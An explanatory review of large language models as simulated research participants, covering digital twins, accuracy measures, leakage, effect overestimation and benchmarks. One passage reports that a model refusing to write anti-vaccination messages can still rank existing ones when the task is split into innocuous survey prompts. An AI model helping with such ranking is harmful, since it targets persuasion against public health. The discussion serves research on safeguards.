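# Large language models as simulated human participants: what they reproduce, where they fail, and how to check them

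## What a simulated participant is and how it is compared with people

A simulated participant is a large language model (a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next) that answers a survey or takes part in an experiment as a person would. It is also called a silicon sample, a synthetic respondent or an AI surrogate. The word "silicon" dates from 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short demographic backstories and compared its answers with a US election survey, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026). Simulated participants are attractive because people take time to recruit, expect payment and tire of long questionnaires. The quality of the simulated answers is hard to judge because "good" can mean several things, and a simulation can do well in one sense while failing badly in another.

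Building a simulated participant takes about a paragraph of text. Here is an invented example:

> Answer the question below as this person would. You are a 46-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, work as a receptionist, go to church about once a month and call yourself a political moderate. Your town council plans to close the public library on Sundays to save money. Do you support the plan? Reply with one number, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

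The opening instruction is followed by the persona, a description of a person that is usually demographic. The sentence about the council is the stimulus, which is what the researcher wants a reaction to. The prompt ends with the question and its permitted answers. The model returns a number, such as 2. The researcher then repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with different personas, chosen so that together they resemble the town. To turn the survey into an experiment, the researcher adds to half of the prompts a statement that the savings will pay for a playground.

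Real studies add precautions. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) rotated three wordings of the instruction and three of the persona. They shuffled the questions, and also any answer options without a natural order, because models favour particular labels. They also put up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers into each new prompt. Most earlier studies asked every question in a fresh prompt, so answers to different questions were paired at random among simulated people with the same demographics.

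The choice of model also matters. A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chatbot, is trained further to follow instructions and be helpful. Both have default answers that reflect their training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, asked eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about party preference, immigration, religion and a Chinese corporate scandal without giving them a persona. Every model's answers differed substantially from the human ones, and larger models were not consistently closer. A persona has to move the model's answers away from these defaults.

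### Four constructions

The library example is a persona prompt, the cheapest construction. Nobody in particular need stand behind it.

A digital twin simulates a particular person. For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. The researchers put each person's questions and answers into one long text, left out the answers they wanted to predict, and asked a model to reply as that person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer instead conducted two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults. The researchers tested simulations based on the interviews alone and on the interviews combined with survey answers.

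Both of those methods change only the prompt. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on human data, which changes its parameters. In a later version of their work, Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on other participants' self-reports and answers, then used it to predict a given person. A section below covers Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments.

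The fourth construction uses interacting agents with memory. The simulated people respond to one another, and a record of what happens to each agent shapes its later behaviour. The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which a community of such agents lived through two simulated days in a town called Smallville. Agents with memory can also take part in experiments. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a study to two operations, Show, which presents information, and Ask, which collects a response. In a guessing game where players aim for two-thirds of the group's average, a program can show everyone the result of a round and then ask for new numbers. Each agent remembers what it saw and answered unless the researcher switches memory off for a particular question.

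Researchers can combine these ways of constructing a simulated participant. For instance, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built some of their twins on Centaur and got worse results than with GPT-4.1.

### Who uses them

Social scientists mostly use simulated participants before a real study, to run pilots, test assumptions and estimate how many people they will need (Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). The 12 researchers who tried out Liu and colleagues' tool saw the same value in it but insisted that simulated results could not replace human evidence. Some polling companies go further and ask a model what the public thinks instead of asking the public, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling. Pew's own test of such surveys went poorly (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Political campaigns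 are also interested, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of hundreds or even thousands of synthetic voters. In market research, Toubia and colleagues count Ipsos and Synthetic Users among the many firms selling simulated customers, and Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a start-up based on the interview twins, has raised $100 million. Social theorists use interacting agents to study how news spreads or how groups coordinate. A few scholars want to simulate people from the past, according to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). That last use worries me mainly because there is no living person to check the results against.

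### Five things to get right

Suppose the town really does poll its residents about the library, and a researcher simulates the same poll. The simulation can succeed or fail at five things:

1. The population average. Residents average 3.0 on the five-point scale, and so do the simulated residents.
2. A treatment effect. Residents who read about the playground answer half a point higher than those who did not, and the simulation shows the same gap.
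3. The spread of answers. The simulated town has the right share of people at each point of the scale, including the furious and the delighted.
4. One individual's answer. The receptionist answered 2, and her twin answers 2.
5. The course of an interaction. Put residents in a meeting, and opinions shift from one round to the next as they do among people.

Success at one of these implies surprisingly little about the others. Take the average and the treatment effect. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is the same for people and for twins:

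treatment effect = average answer in condition 1 − average answer in condition 0

If the simulated residents are one point too friendly to the council in both conditions, both averages are wrong but the effect is right, because the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. A model can also match the overall average but miss the effect, because the playground has no influence on its answers.

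For a similar reason, a simulation can predict individuals more accurately but the population less accurately. If 100 voters are split evenly on a proposal, a simulation that gets 60 of them right and makes 20 mistakes in each direction still reports a 50–50 split. A better-informed simulation might get 70 right but report 80–20, because all 30 of its mistakes turn opponents into supporters. Wang and colleagues found that giving models more information about each person made individual predictions more accurate but sometimes made the population estimate worse. The match to the population levelled off at around 50 to 100 simulated individuals, since adding more reduces random noise but not systematic error.

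Verasight, a polling firm, separately scores how well simulated polls match overall percentages, subgroup results and individual respondents' answers. It also tests them on questions that were not in the model's training data.

Interactions are the hardest of the five to score. In the Smallville study, 100 people compared answers that agents gave in interviews with answers a human had written for the same characters. This tests whether the agents' behaviour is believable, which is easier to achieve than matching what real people would do in the same situation. A repeated game allows a stricter test, in which the model plays on from its own moves, so a mistake in round two can affect round three. This shows whether the whole course of play looks human. Having the model predict each move from the player's real earlier moves does not, because its mistakes don't carry over to later rounds.

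### The measures

Write *h* for a person's answer and *s* for the simulated answer paired with it. Most studies of individuals begin with the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average size of the gap between *h* and *s*, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

accuracy = 1 − MAD ÷ range of the scale

A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Other studies, including Wang and colleagues', use "accuracy" to mean the share of answers that match exactly, which is a much stricter measure.

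People do not reproduce their own answers perfectly either, and many authors therefore divide by test–retest accuracy, the score people get when they answer the same questions again and the researcher compares the two sets:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the simulation ÷ test–retest accuracy

Correlation asks a different question, namely whether the people who gave higher answers than others also have simulated counterparts who did so. With *h̄* and *s̄* for the two averages,

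r = Σ(h − h̄)(s − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Correlation runs from −1 (exactly reversed order) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1, and adding the same error to every answer does not change it. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might answer 3 and 3, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs miss by one point per person, so their accuracy is identical, but only the twins with full information put the two people in the right order.

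The meaning of a reported correlation depends on what it is computed across. Peng and colleagues compute it across people for each question. Earlier work on twins built from interviews computed it across questions for each person, which produced much higher numbers. Research on experiments usually computes it across treatments, comparing predicted with measured effects, and this correlation can be high even if every predicted effect is too large.

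Two measures compare whole groups and need no pairing of individuals. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps between the shares choosing each option and halves the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share of people choosing an option − share of simulated participants choosing it|

It equals the fraction of simulated answers that would have to change for the two distributions to agree. The other is the ratio of standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how far answers scatter around their average:

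spread ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers ÷ standard deviation of human answers

A ratio below 1 is under-dispersion: the simulated people are more alike than the real ones.

### Ten residents

Ten residents answer the library question 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, for an average of 3. Three simulations of these residents have the same average. In the first, every simulated resident answers 3. The second gives the human answers in reverse order, so the overall distribution matches exactly but eight of the ten individual answers are wrong. The third pulls people towards the middle, with 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4.

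| Measure | Everyone answers 3 | Right answers, wrong people | Pulled towards the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (human: 3.0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy (1 − MAD ÷ range) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Exact matches | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Correlation | undefined | −0.88 | 0.88 |
| Total variation distance | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spread ratio | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first simulation, the ten gaps are 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1. The answer scale has a range of 4, so accuracy is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The human shares for options 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the simulated shares are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The absolute differences sum to 1.4, half of which is 0.7. Correlation is undefined because *s* never varies, so the formula divides by zero (Peng and colleagues record such cases as 0).

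So a simulation that doesn't represent individual people in any useful sense gets the average exactly right and has an accuracy of 0.75. Accuracy of this kind is high even for random answers, which would score about 0.62 on average for these ten residents. Peng and colleagues got 0.629 from random answers to their own, much larger set of questions.

The score from random guessing matters even more after normalisation. In Toubia and colleagues' data, twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.72% and people repeating their own answers scored 81.72%. Dividing the first by the second gives the twins a normalised score of about 88%, but random guessing, which scored 59.17%, normalises to 72%. The twins covered a little over half of the distance between guessing and human consistency.

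Total variation distance ignores the order of the answer options. If everyone in a town answers 5, a simulation that always answers 4 and one that always answers 1 both get a distance of 1, the worst possible. Wasserstein distance takes the order into account by measuring how far along the scale the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses both measures in its tests.

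The measures described so far take one question at a time, so a simulated population can match people on each question while combining answers in ways that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers and measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of those distances and divided it by the same figure for real respondents compared with each other. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. Six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one US survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on another. A simple generator that drew each answer independently from the human percentages scored better, at 1.16 and 1.25. The generator had the advantage of being fitted to the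 same people it was tested on, and larger models or longer answer histories sometimes closed the gap.

### Leakage

A model can also score well on any of these measures because of leakage, the presence of a study's materials or results in its training data. Its agreement with people may then reflect memorization of the published finding. Peng and colleagues found what looks like a case of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment and none in a newly designed one. Miller reports that the problem grows with each generation of models, because newer ones have trained on more recent studies and can search the web for the rest.

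## Predicting the results of survey experiments

One good test for leakage is to have a model predict the results of studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to survey experiments, in which respondents are randomly assigned to read different versions of a text and then all answer the same questions. Survey experiments suit a language model about as well as any setting could, because the whole experiment is text. The paper appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, but its main model is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

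### Seventy experiments

The researchers collected 70 preregistered US experiments with nationally representative samples and 119,330 participants in total, about 1,700 per experiment. Because one experiment can compare several texts and ask several questions, the 70 yielded 469 effects. Preregistration means that the people who ran each experiment filed a record of what they would measure and how they would analyse it before collecting data. This leaves less room for reporting only the comparisons that worked, so the archive should contain many weak and absent effects, and a model that always predicted a sizeable effect would score poorly.

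For each experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text from one condition and the survey question. They repeated this for every condition, varying the descriptions so that the simulated respondents together resembled a representative sample. They calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions, rather than asking GPT-4 what the experiment had found.

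The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint of the same work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on an earlier version of the archive, which had 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4 predicted experimental results about as accurately as pooled human forecasts. This is a demanding comparison because averaging many people's guesses partly cancels out their individual mistakes. The preprint had made a stronger claim, describing GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" the human forecasters. According to Bickley, a researcher at QUT in Australia who wrote about the study when it appeared, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The model and the people must therefore make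 somewhat different mistakes.

Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high for those that had not been published or posted publicly by then. In the preprint, it was 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly above the figure for the whole archive. This is evidence against leakage, because GPT-4's predictions should have been less accurate for unpublished studies if it had memorized published results. GPT-4 may still have drawn on older experiments with similar messages, as a human expert does, and it may not do as well on a subject with little research behind it.

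Prominent open-weight models also produced high correlations. This matters for anyone who wants to repeat the work because, as Bickley points out, a company can change or retire a proprietary model such as GPT-4 without notice. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning made the predictions of their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers on studies absent from the training data. However, a model can get better at matching this distribution without getting better at predicting treatment effects.

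### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 systematically predicted effects that were too large, at around twice their real size according to Bickley. A correlation does not detect this, because doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged.

Suppose the council tests five messages in favour of closing the library on Sundays and measures support on a 100-point scale. The numbers here are invented.

| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect | Prediction halved |
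|---|---|---|---|
| Few people visit on Sundays | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff need a day off | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Online borrowing will continue | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Taxes will not rise | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| The savings will pay for a playground | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The correlation between predicted and real effects is 0.89, but the predictions are off by 3 points on average, which is as large as the average real effect. Halving the predictions reduces the average error to 0.6 points and leaves the correlation unchanged.

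The original predictions are good enough for choosing a message. The council would pick the tax message, which has the highest predicted effect, and gain 4 points. The playground message would have gained 5, and a message picked at random would have gained 3 on average.

Planning the size of a study is another matter. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, is

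people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of answers)² ÷ (expected effect)²

If the standard deviation is 25 points and the predicted effect of the tax message is 10 points, the rule gives 16 × 625 ÷ 100, or 100 people per group. The real effect is 4 points, which requires 625 per group. A council that recruited 100 per group would detect the real effect only about one time in five, and would most likely conclude that the message does nothing. Because the rule divides by the square of the expected effect, a prediction twice the real effect leads a researcher to recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

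The right factor for scaling down predicted effects has to come from experiments whose real results are known, and it may not carry over to the next kind of study. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of something online. The tests here compared news headlines from the Upworthy Research Archive, which records how often readers clicked on each. Spotify's researchers asked GPT-4o-mini how often a typical reader would click on each headline, and when they analysed its predictions as if they were human data, they recovered only 39% of the real effect. Halving those predictions would have made them worse. The model was smaller than GPT-4, the prompt asked for a typical user's rate instead of simulating many respondents, and the outcome was a click. Any of these differences could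 explain why the error changed direction.

Part of an overestimate can also come from the units. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, and simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones, so dividing by the standard deviation of the simulated answers makes the effect look bigger.

### Telling similar messages apart

A figure like 0.85 can also mislead because it pools effects from many experiments on different subjects, and a model can predict that mixture well without helping the council. Suppose two experiments each test two messages. In the first, the messages raise support by 5 and 4 points, and the model predicts rises of 8 and 10. In the second, they lower support by 5 and 4 points, and the model predicts falls of 8 and 10. The model ranks the messages backwards in both experiments, yet the correlation across the four effects is 0.98, mostly because the model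 gets the direction right on each subject.

Megastudies are a harder test. A megastudy compares many interventions on a shared outcome in a single large experiment, so distinguishing one topic from another does not improve the model's score. The real effects also tend to be close together, so noise in the human data can change their order. Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 15 megastudies with 606 effects, about 40 per study. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task.

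This supports a fairly modest use of the model. A team with forty candidate messages and money to test eight could use it to choose the eight. Its shortlist would be similar in quality to one from a panel of experts and would be ready in an afternoon, but it would be unwise to skip the test.

### Subgroups

Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though they were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

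Some of the racial gap could come from noise in the human results. White respondents are the majority in a representative US sample, so an experiment measures its effect on them more precisely than its effect on Black respondents, for example. Noisier human results lower the correlation even if the model predicts both groups equally well, unless the analysis corrects for the noise. This explanation does not work for the gap between parties, since Republicans are not a majority of Americans.

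Good accuracy in every group also doesn't by itself show that a model captures how groups differ. If a message moves everyone by about the same amount, a model that ignores the persona will predict the effect as accurately for each group as for the whole country. To show that a model captures group differences, a researcher has to find effects that differ between groups and check whether the model predicts the difference.

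### Uses and misuse

To learn how such predictions might affect scientific practice, the *Nature* team asked 460 social scientists how they would probably use them and what risks they saw. The team then used its two archives to assess several applications, including pilot testing and choosing interventions, which the library example illustrates. Another application is identifying effects that need replication, meaning that the experiment should be run again. A published effect far from the predicted one would be a natural candidate. But a true discovery that nobody expected would also be far from the prediction, so researchers can use the comparison only to decide which effects to check.

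The team assessed the risks of bias and misuse. For misuse, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intentions to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages and still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. The same skill helps a health department choose a good message. This misuse is also hard to block, because each prompt can look like an ordinary survey question to an imaginary person, and the ranking appears only when the user compares the averages. Bickley argues that safeguards therefore have to go beyond blocking obviously harmful prompts, for instance by guarding against the use of AI to rank or target harmful persuasion.

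### Experiments outside the questionnaire

All 70 experiments in the main archive took place in the United States, and in nearly every respect they were well suited to prediction by a language model. Participants read something and then reported an attitude or an intention. Predicting these answers well is not the same as predicting behavior, because someone who says they will get vaccinated may never book the appointment.

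Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they take a job or give to a charity. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested how well OpenAI's models predict their results. They searched leading economics journals from 2000 to 2024 and found 6,544 papers that contained relevant keywords. They then used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, followed by a manual check, to identify the actual field experiments, which left 276 papers with 1,261 conclusions. The topics included discrimination in hiring, incentives in schools, household finance and enrolment in health care.

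Chen and colleagues used a model to predict the conclusions of experiments, whereas Cui and colleagues, discussed in the next section, simulated the participants in psychology experiments. Claude extracted a description of each experiment (its aim, treatments, duration, participants, outcomes and workflow) and wrote two false alternatives to each true conclusion. If a paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. The researchers then gave a GPT model the description and the three options in shuffled order, and had it pick one. They repeated each question 20 times and took the share of correct picks.

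They tried two prompts. One asked for the choice straight away, and the other asked the model to first set out the considerations that should decide it (chain of thought).

| Model | Correct, direct prompt | Correct, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would score 33%, but a fairer baseline is closer to 50%, because leading journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect, and a guesser who never picks "unrelated" has only two options left. GPT-4o scores well above that. But the task is much easier than the one in the *Nature* study, since the model only has to get the direction right. Chen and colleagues removed the effect sizes from the 86 conclusions that gave them, so that "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income". The 78% score therefore doesn't measure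 whether a model overestimates effects in the field.

Their check for leakage is also weaker. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and its accuracy was higher on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. But GPT-4o could still have trained on the working-paper version of a 2024 article, because economists usually circulate working papers long before journals publish them. Ashokkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a study as unseen only if it had been neither published nor posted publicly before the model's training data ended.

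Accuracy was nearly 100% on 71% of the conclusions and close to zero on 18%, so the model was almost always right or almost always wrong on about nine conclusions in ten. Asking it 30 times instead of 10 changed nothing. Because the model gave nearly the same answer every time on most of its mistakes, a user cannot find the bad predictions by looking for inconsistent answers.

Chen and colleagues attributed the failures to complex social issues, namely ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is weak. They had Claude label each conclusion by topic and by whether its tone was positive or negative, then used a regression to estimate how much each label contributed to accuracy. No topic had a significant effect on its own, but combinations of topic and tone did. For example, the models tended to be right about ethnicity when the conclusion was positive, which would fit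 a bias towards agreeable results. For ethical dilemmas the pattern was reversed. All the labels together explained at most 8% of the variation in accuracy. For GPT-4o with chain of thought, the best performer, they explained 2% and were not jointly significant. The regression also left out 306 of the 1,261 conclusions because Claude's content filter had blocked the labelling, and such a filter is most likely to block the sensitive topics that the analysis was about.

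## Repeating published psychology experiments

Psychology has many experiments with known human results, so it is an obvious place to test simulated participants. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) named this kind of test the Turing Experiment. The model simulates a whole sample of participants, rather than one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game, and the researcher checks whether the sample behaves as people did in the original study.

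Aher and colleagues repeated four classic experiments with simulated participants who differed only in name and title. One prompt presented a sentence and ended with "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was", and they took the model's probabilities for the possible endings as her answer. In the ultimatum game, participants accept or reject an offered share of a sum of money. The garden-path experiment tests whether people recognise that a sentence most readers find confusing, such as "The old man the boat", is grammatical. Stanley Milgram's experiment measured how many electric shocks people would give a stranger on an experimenter's orders. In the wisdom-of-crowds experiment, people estimate quantities they don't know, and their errors partly cancel out.

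Aher and colleagues wrote new garden-path sentences, a new obedience scenario and new general-knowledge questions to limit leakage. Larger models came closer to the human results in the first three experiments, and the largest reproduced all three findings. In the fourth, larger models did no better and possibly worse. Most participants simulated by recent models, including GPT-4, gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 °C, which hardly anyone in a real crowd knows. The researchers called this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it, because older GPT models did not show it.

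Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, used GPT-3.5 to try to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had rerun well-known psychology studies on new participants. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model kept giving the same supposedly correct answer, so the responses did not vary. The model also gave its politics as conservative 99.6% of the time, and as liberal 99.3% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

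### 156 experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) increased the number of experiments from a handful to 156. The latest version of the paper, from 2025, tests GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now old.

A scenario experiment works like a survey experiment, except that participants read about an invented situation, such as a manager turning down a request for leave, and say what they think of it or would do. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team chose experiments from the past decade in five leading psychology and management journals. Li reasoned that because human participants answer without having lived through the situation, a model might manage it too. The team gave each model the experimental materials, varied the simulated population, and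 repeated the original analysis as closely as possible, using the same software. This produced nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 tests of interactions.

A main effect is the overall difference that one factor makes. An interaction means that this difference depends on another factor. For example, the playground message might persuade parents but have no effect on anyone else.

A simulation replicated an effect if its result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Depending on the model, simulations replicated 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), an independent test on published media experiments, found a similar rate for main effects (84 of 111) but replicated only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, because detecting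 them takes larger samples.

The rates may be somewhat inflated. According to Tsinghua's account, the team checked a model's conclusions against the originals, then adapted the materials when the model struggled with a concept or gave identical answers every time. This is a sensible way to get usable data, but if researchers adjust prompts after seeing whether the results agree, some of the agreement will come from the adjustments. Aher and colleagues guarded against this by rewording prompts only until the model reliably gave a permitted answer, before looking at the experimental result.

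The sizes of the effects matched less well than their directions. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between human and simulated effect sizes at roughly 0.5, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4 on survey experiments. The simulated effects were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured them with Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The simulated Fisher z values were about two to three times the human ones. A human effect of r = 0.20 would therefore be about 0.38 in the simulation if z doubled, or 0.54 if it tripled.

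### Effects that people did not show

When the original study had found no significant effect, the models still produced one 68–83% of the time.

One cause is that simulated participants are too alike. A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the scatter inside them. With 100 people per group,

t = difference ÷ (standard deviation × √0.02)

and a value above about 2 counts as significant. Suppose two versions of a scenario differ by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, t is 0.7, and the researcher reports no effect. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same difference gives a t of 3.5. Li offers this explanation himself: human minds wander, while a model called many times remains essentially the same model. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025)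 adds evidence from reruns of 14 Many Labs 2 studies. Setting the temperature low, which reduces the randomness in a model's answers, left almost no variation and led to overestimated effects.

Cui and colleagues also suggest that the simulated data may be less noisy than the human samples and so reveal real effects that the human studies missed. That is probably true in some cases. But the method would be defensible only if it were true of most of the human null results, and I see no evidence for that.

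Suppose a researcher tests 100 hypotheses, of which 40 describe effects that people really show. A simulation produces significant results for 80% of the real effects and 80% of the absent ones, and both rates are within the ranges that Cui and colleagues found. A good human experiment would also detect 80% of the real effects, but it would give false alarms for only 5% of the absent ones.

| Method | Significant, effect is real | Significant, no real effect | Share of significant results that are real |
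|---|---|---|---|
| Human experiment | 32 | 3 | 91% |
| Simulation | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Simulation, predicted direction only | 32 | 24 | 57% |

Before running the simulation, the researcher knew that 40% of the hypotheses were true. Among those the simulation supports, 40% are true. The 20 hypotheses it doesn't support include 8 real effects, which is 40% again, so the simulation has told the researcher nothing. In general,

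odds after a significant result = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is 16 for the human experiment and 1 for the simulation. With a false alarm rate of 68%, the lowest in the published range, 44% of the supported hypotheses would be true.

The last row of the table assumes that half of the false alarms contradict the hypothesis, so a researcher who predicted the direction beforehand can discard them. That helps, but 57% is still far below 91%. The correlation of 0.5 suggests that the sizes of the simulated effects also carry some information, so ranking hypotheses by predicted effect size makes better use of a simulation than counting significant results.

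### Sensitive topics

On socially sensitive topics, such as race and gender, the models instead missed effects that people had shown. Hullman and colleagues report that the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42%. According to Tsinghua's account, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the team told them to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to the safeguards that companies build in.

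A model that gives safe answers can hide an effect that an experiment would find in people. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an intervention raises the share of people who believe that cooperating will benefit them from 25% to 75%. People cooperate only if they believe this, so their cooperation rate rises by 50 percentage points. A model with the same beliefs but a tendency to be nice cooperates every time, so the intervention has no effect on its cooperation rate. Similarly, an experiment on gender bias would find no effect if the model gave a male and a female manager identical ratings to be fair.

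A model may be able to predict how people behave without being able to simulate them accurately. Zheng and colleagues built 30 experiments based on classic human studies and tested models in two ways: by asking them to predict the direction of an intervention's effect, and by having them play the participants. The best model scored 0.847 on direction when asked to predict it and 0.453 when simulating participants. In many of these experiments, participants react to one another, so errors can build up more than in a single questionnaire.

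Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then diverged notably from people's, and so did the answers of Centaur, even though it was trained on psychology experiments.

### Which human results to trust

Published human results, which have so far served as the correct answers, are often wrong. In the project described in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 292 researchers retested findings from 164 papers, according to Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope*. Findings from 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect was r = 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

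Scoring a simulation against published findings rewards it for reproducing false ones and penalizes it for correctly failing to reproduce them. When published effects shrink on replication, the simulation's overestimates also turn out to be larger than they first appeared. If a published correlation of 0.25 is really 0.10, a simulation that doubles the published Fisher z value gives 0.47, nearly five times the true value.

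HumanStudy-Bench is a benchmark designed with this problem in mind. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, released it in February, and in May they revised it in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. It turns a published study into a program that anyone can rerun with a different model or persona:

1. Filter. A language model checks that the paper documents its materials and statistics and that the study needs no special equipment. Human reviewers make the final decision.
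2. Extract. A model pulls out the conditions, wording, sample and statistical tests, together with the human results.
3. Execute. The program shows each simulated participant the right materials in the right order and stores the answers.
4. Evaluate. The program runs the original statistical tests on the simulated answers and compares the results with the published ones.

The team selected 12 studies from about 100 candidates, including Asch's 1946 work on first impressions and a 1995 trust game. The May version screens each hypothesis separately and scores only the 45 supported by later independent studies or meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), which either tested much the same comparison or established the broader effect.

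The main score, the Probability Alignment Score, begins with the strength of the evidence on each side. A Bayes factor Λ measures how many times better the data fit a real effect than no effect. Treating the two as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the effect is real is

π = Λ ÷ (1 + Λ)

and the score is the probability that humans and simulations agree:

score = π(human) × π(simulated) + [1 − π(human)] × [1 − π(simulated)]

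If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the score is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.23. If the human data make the effect 50% likely, the score is 0.5 whatever the simulation shows, so a model isn't penalized for failing to reproduce noise. For directional hypotheses, the score distinguishes positive, negative and absent effects, so strong effects in opposite directions count as disagreement.

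A second score, the Effect Consistency Score, compares the sizes of the real and predicted effects. It works like a correlation but also penalises predictions that are too large or too spread out. For the five library messages in the previous section, the correlation between real and predicted effects was 0.89. An unweighted version of this score would be 0.38, and halving the predictions would raise it to 0.88.

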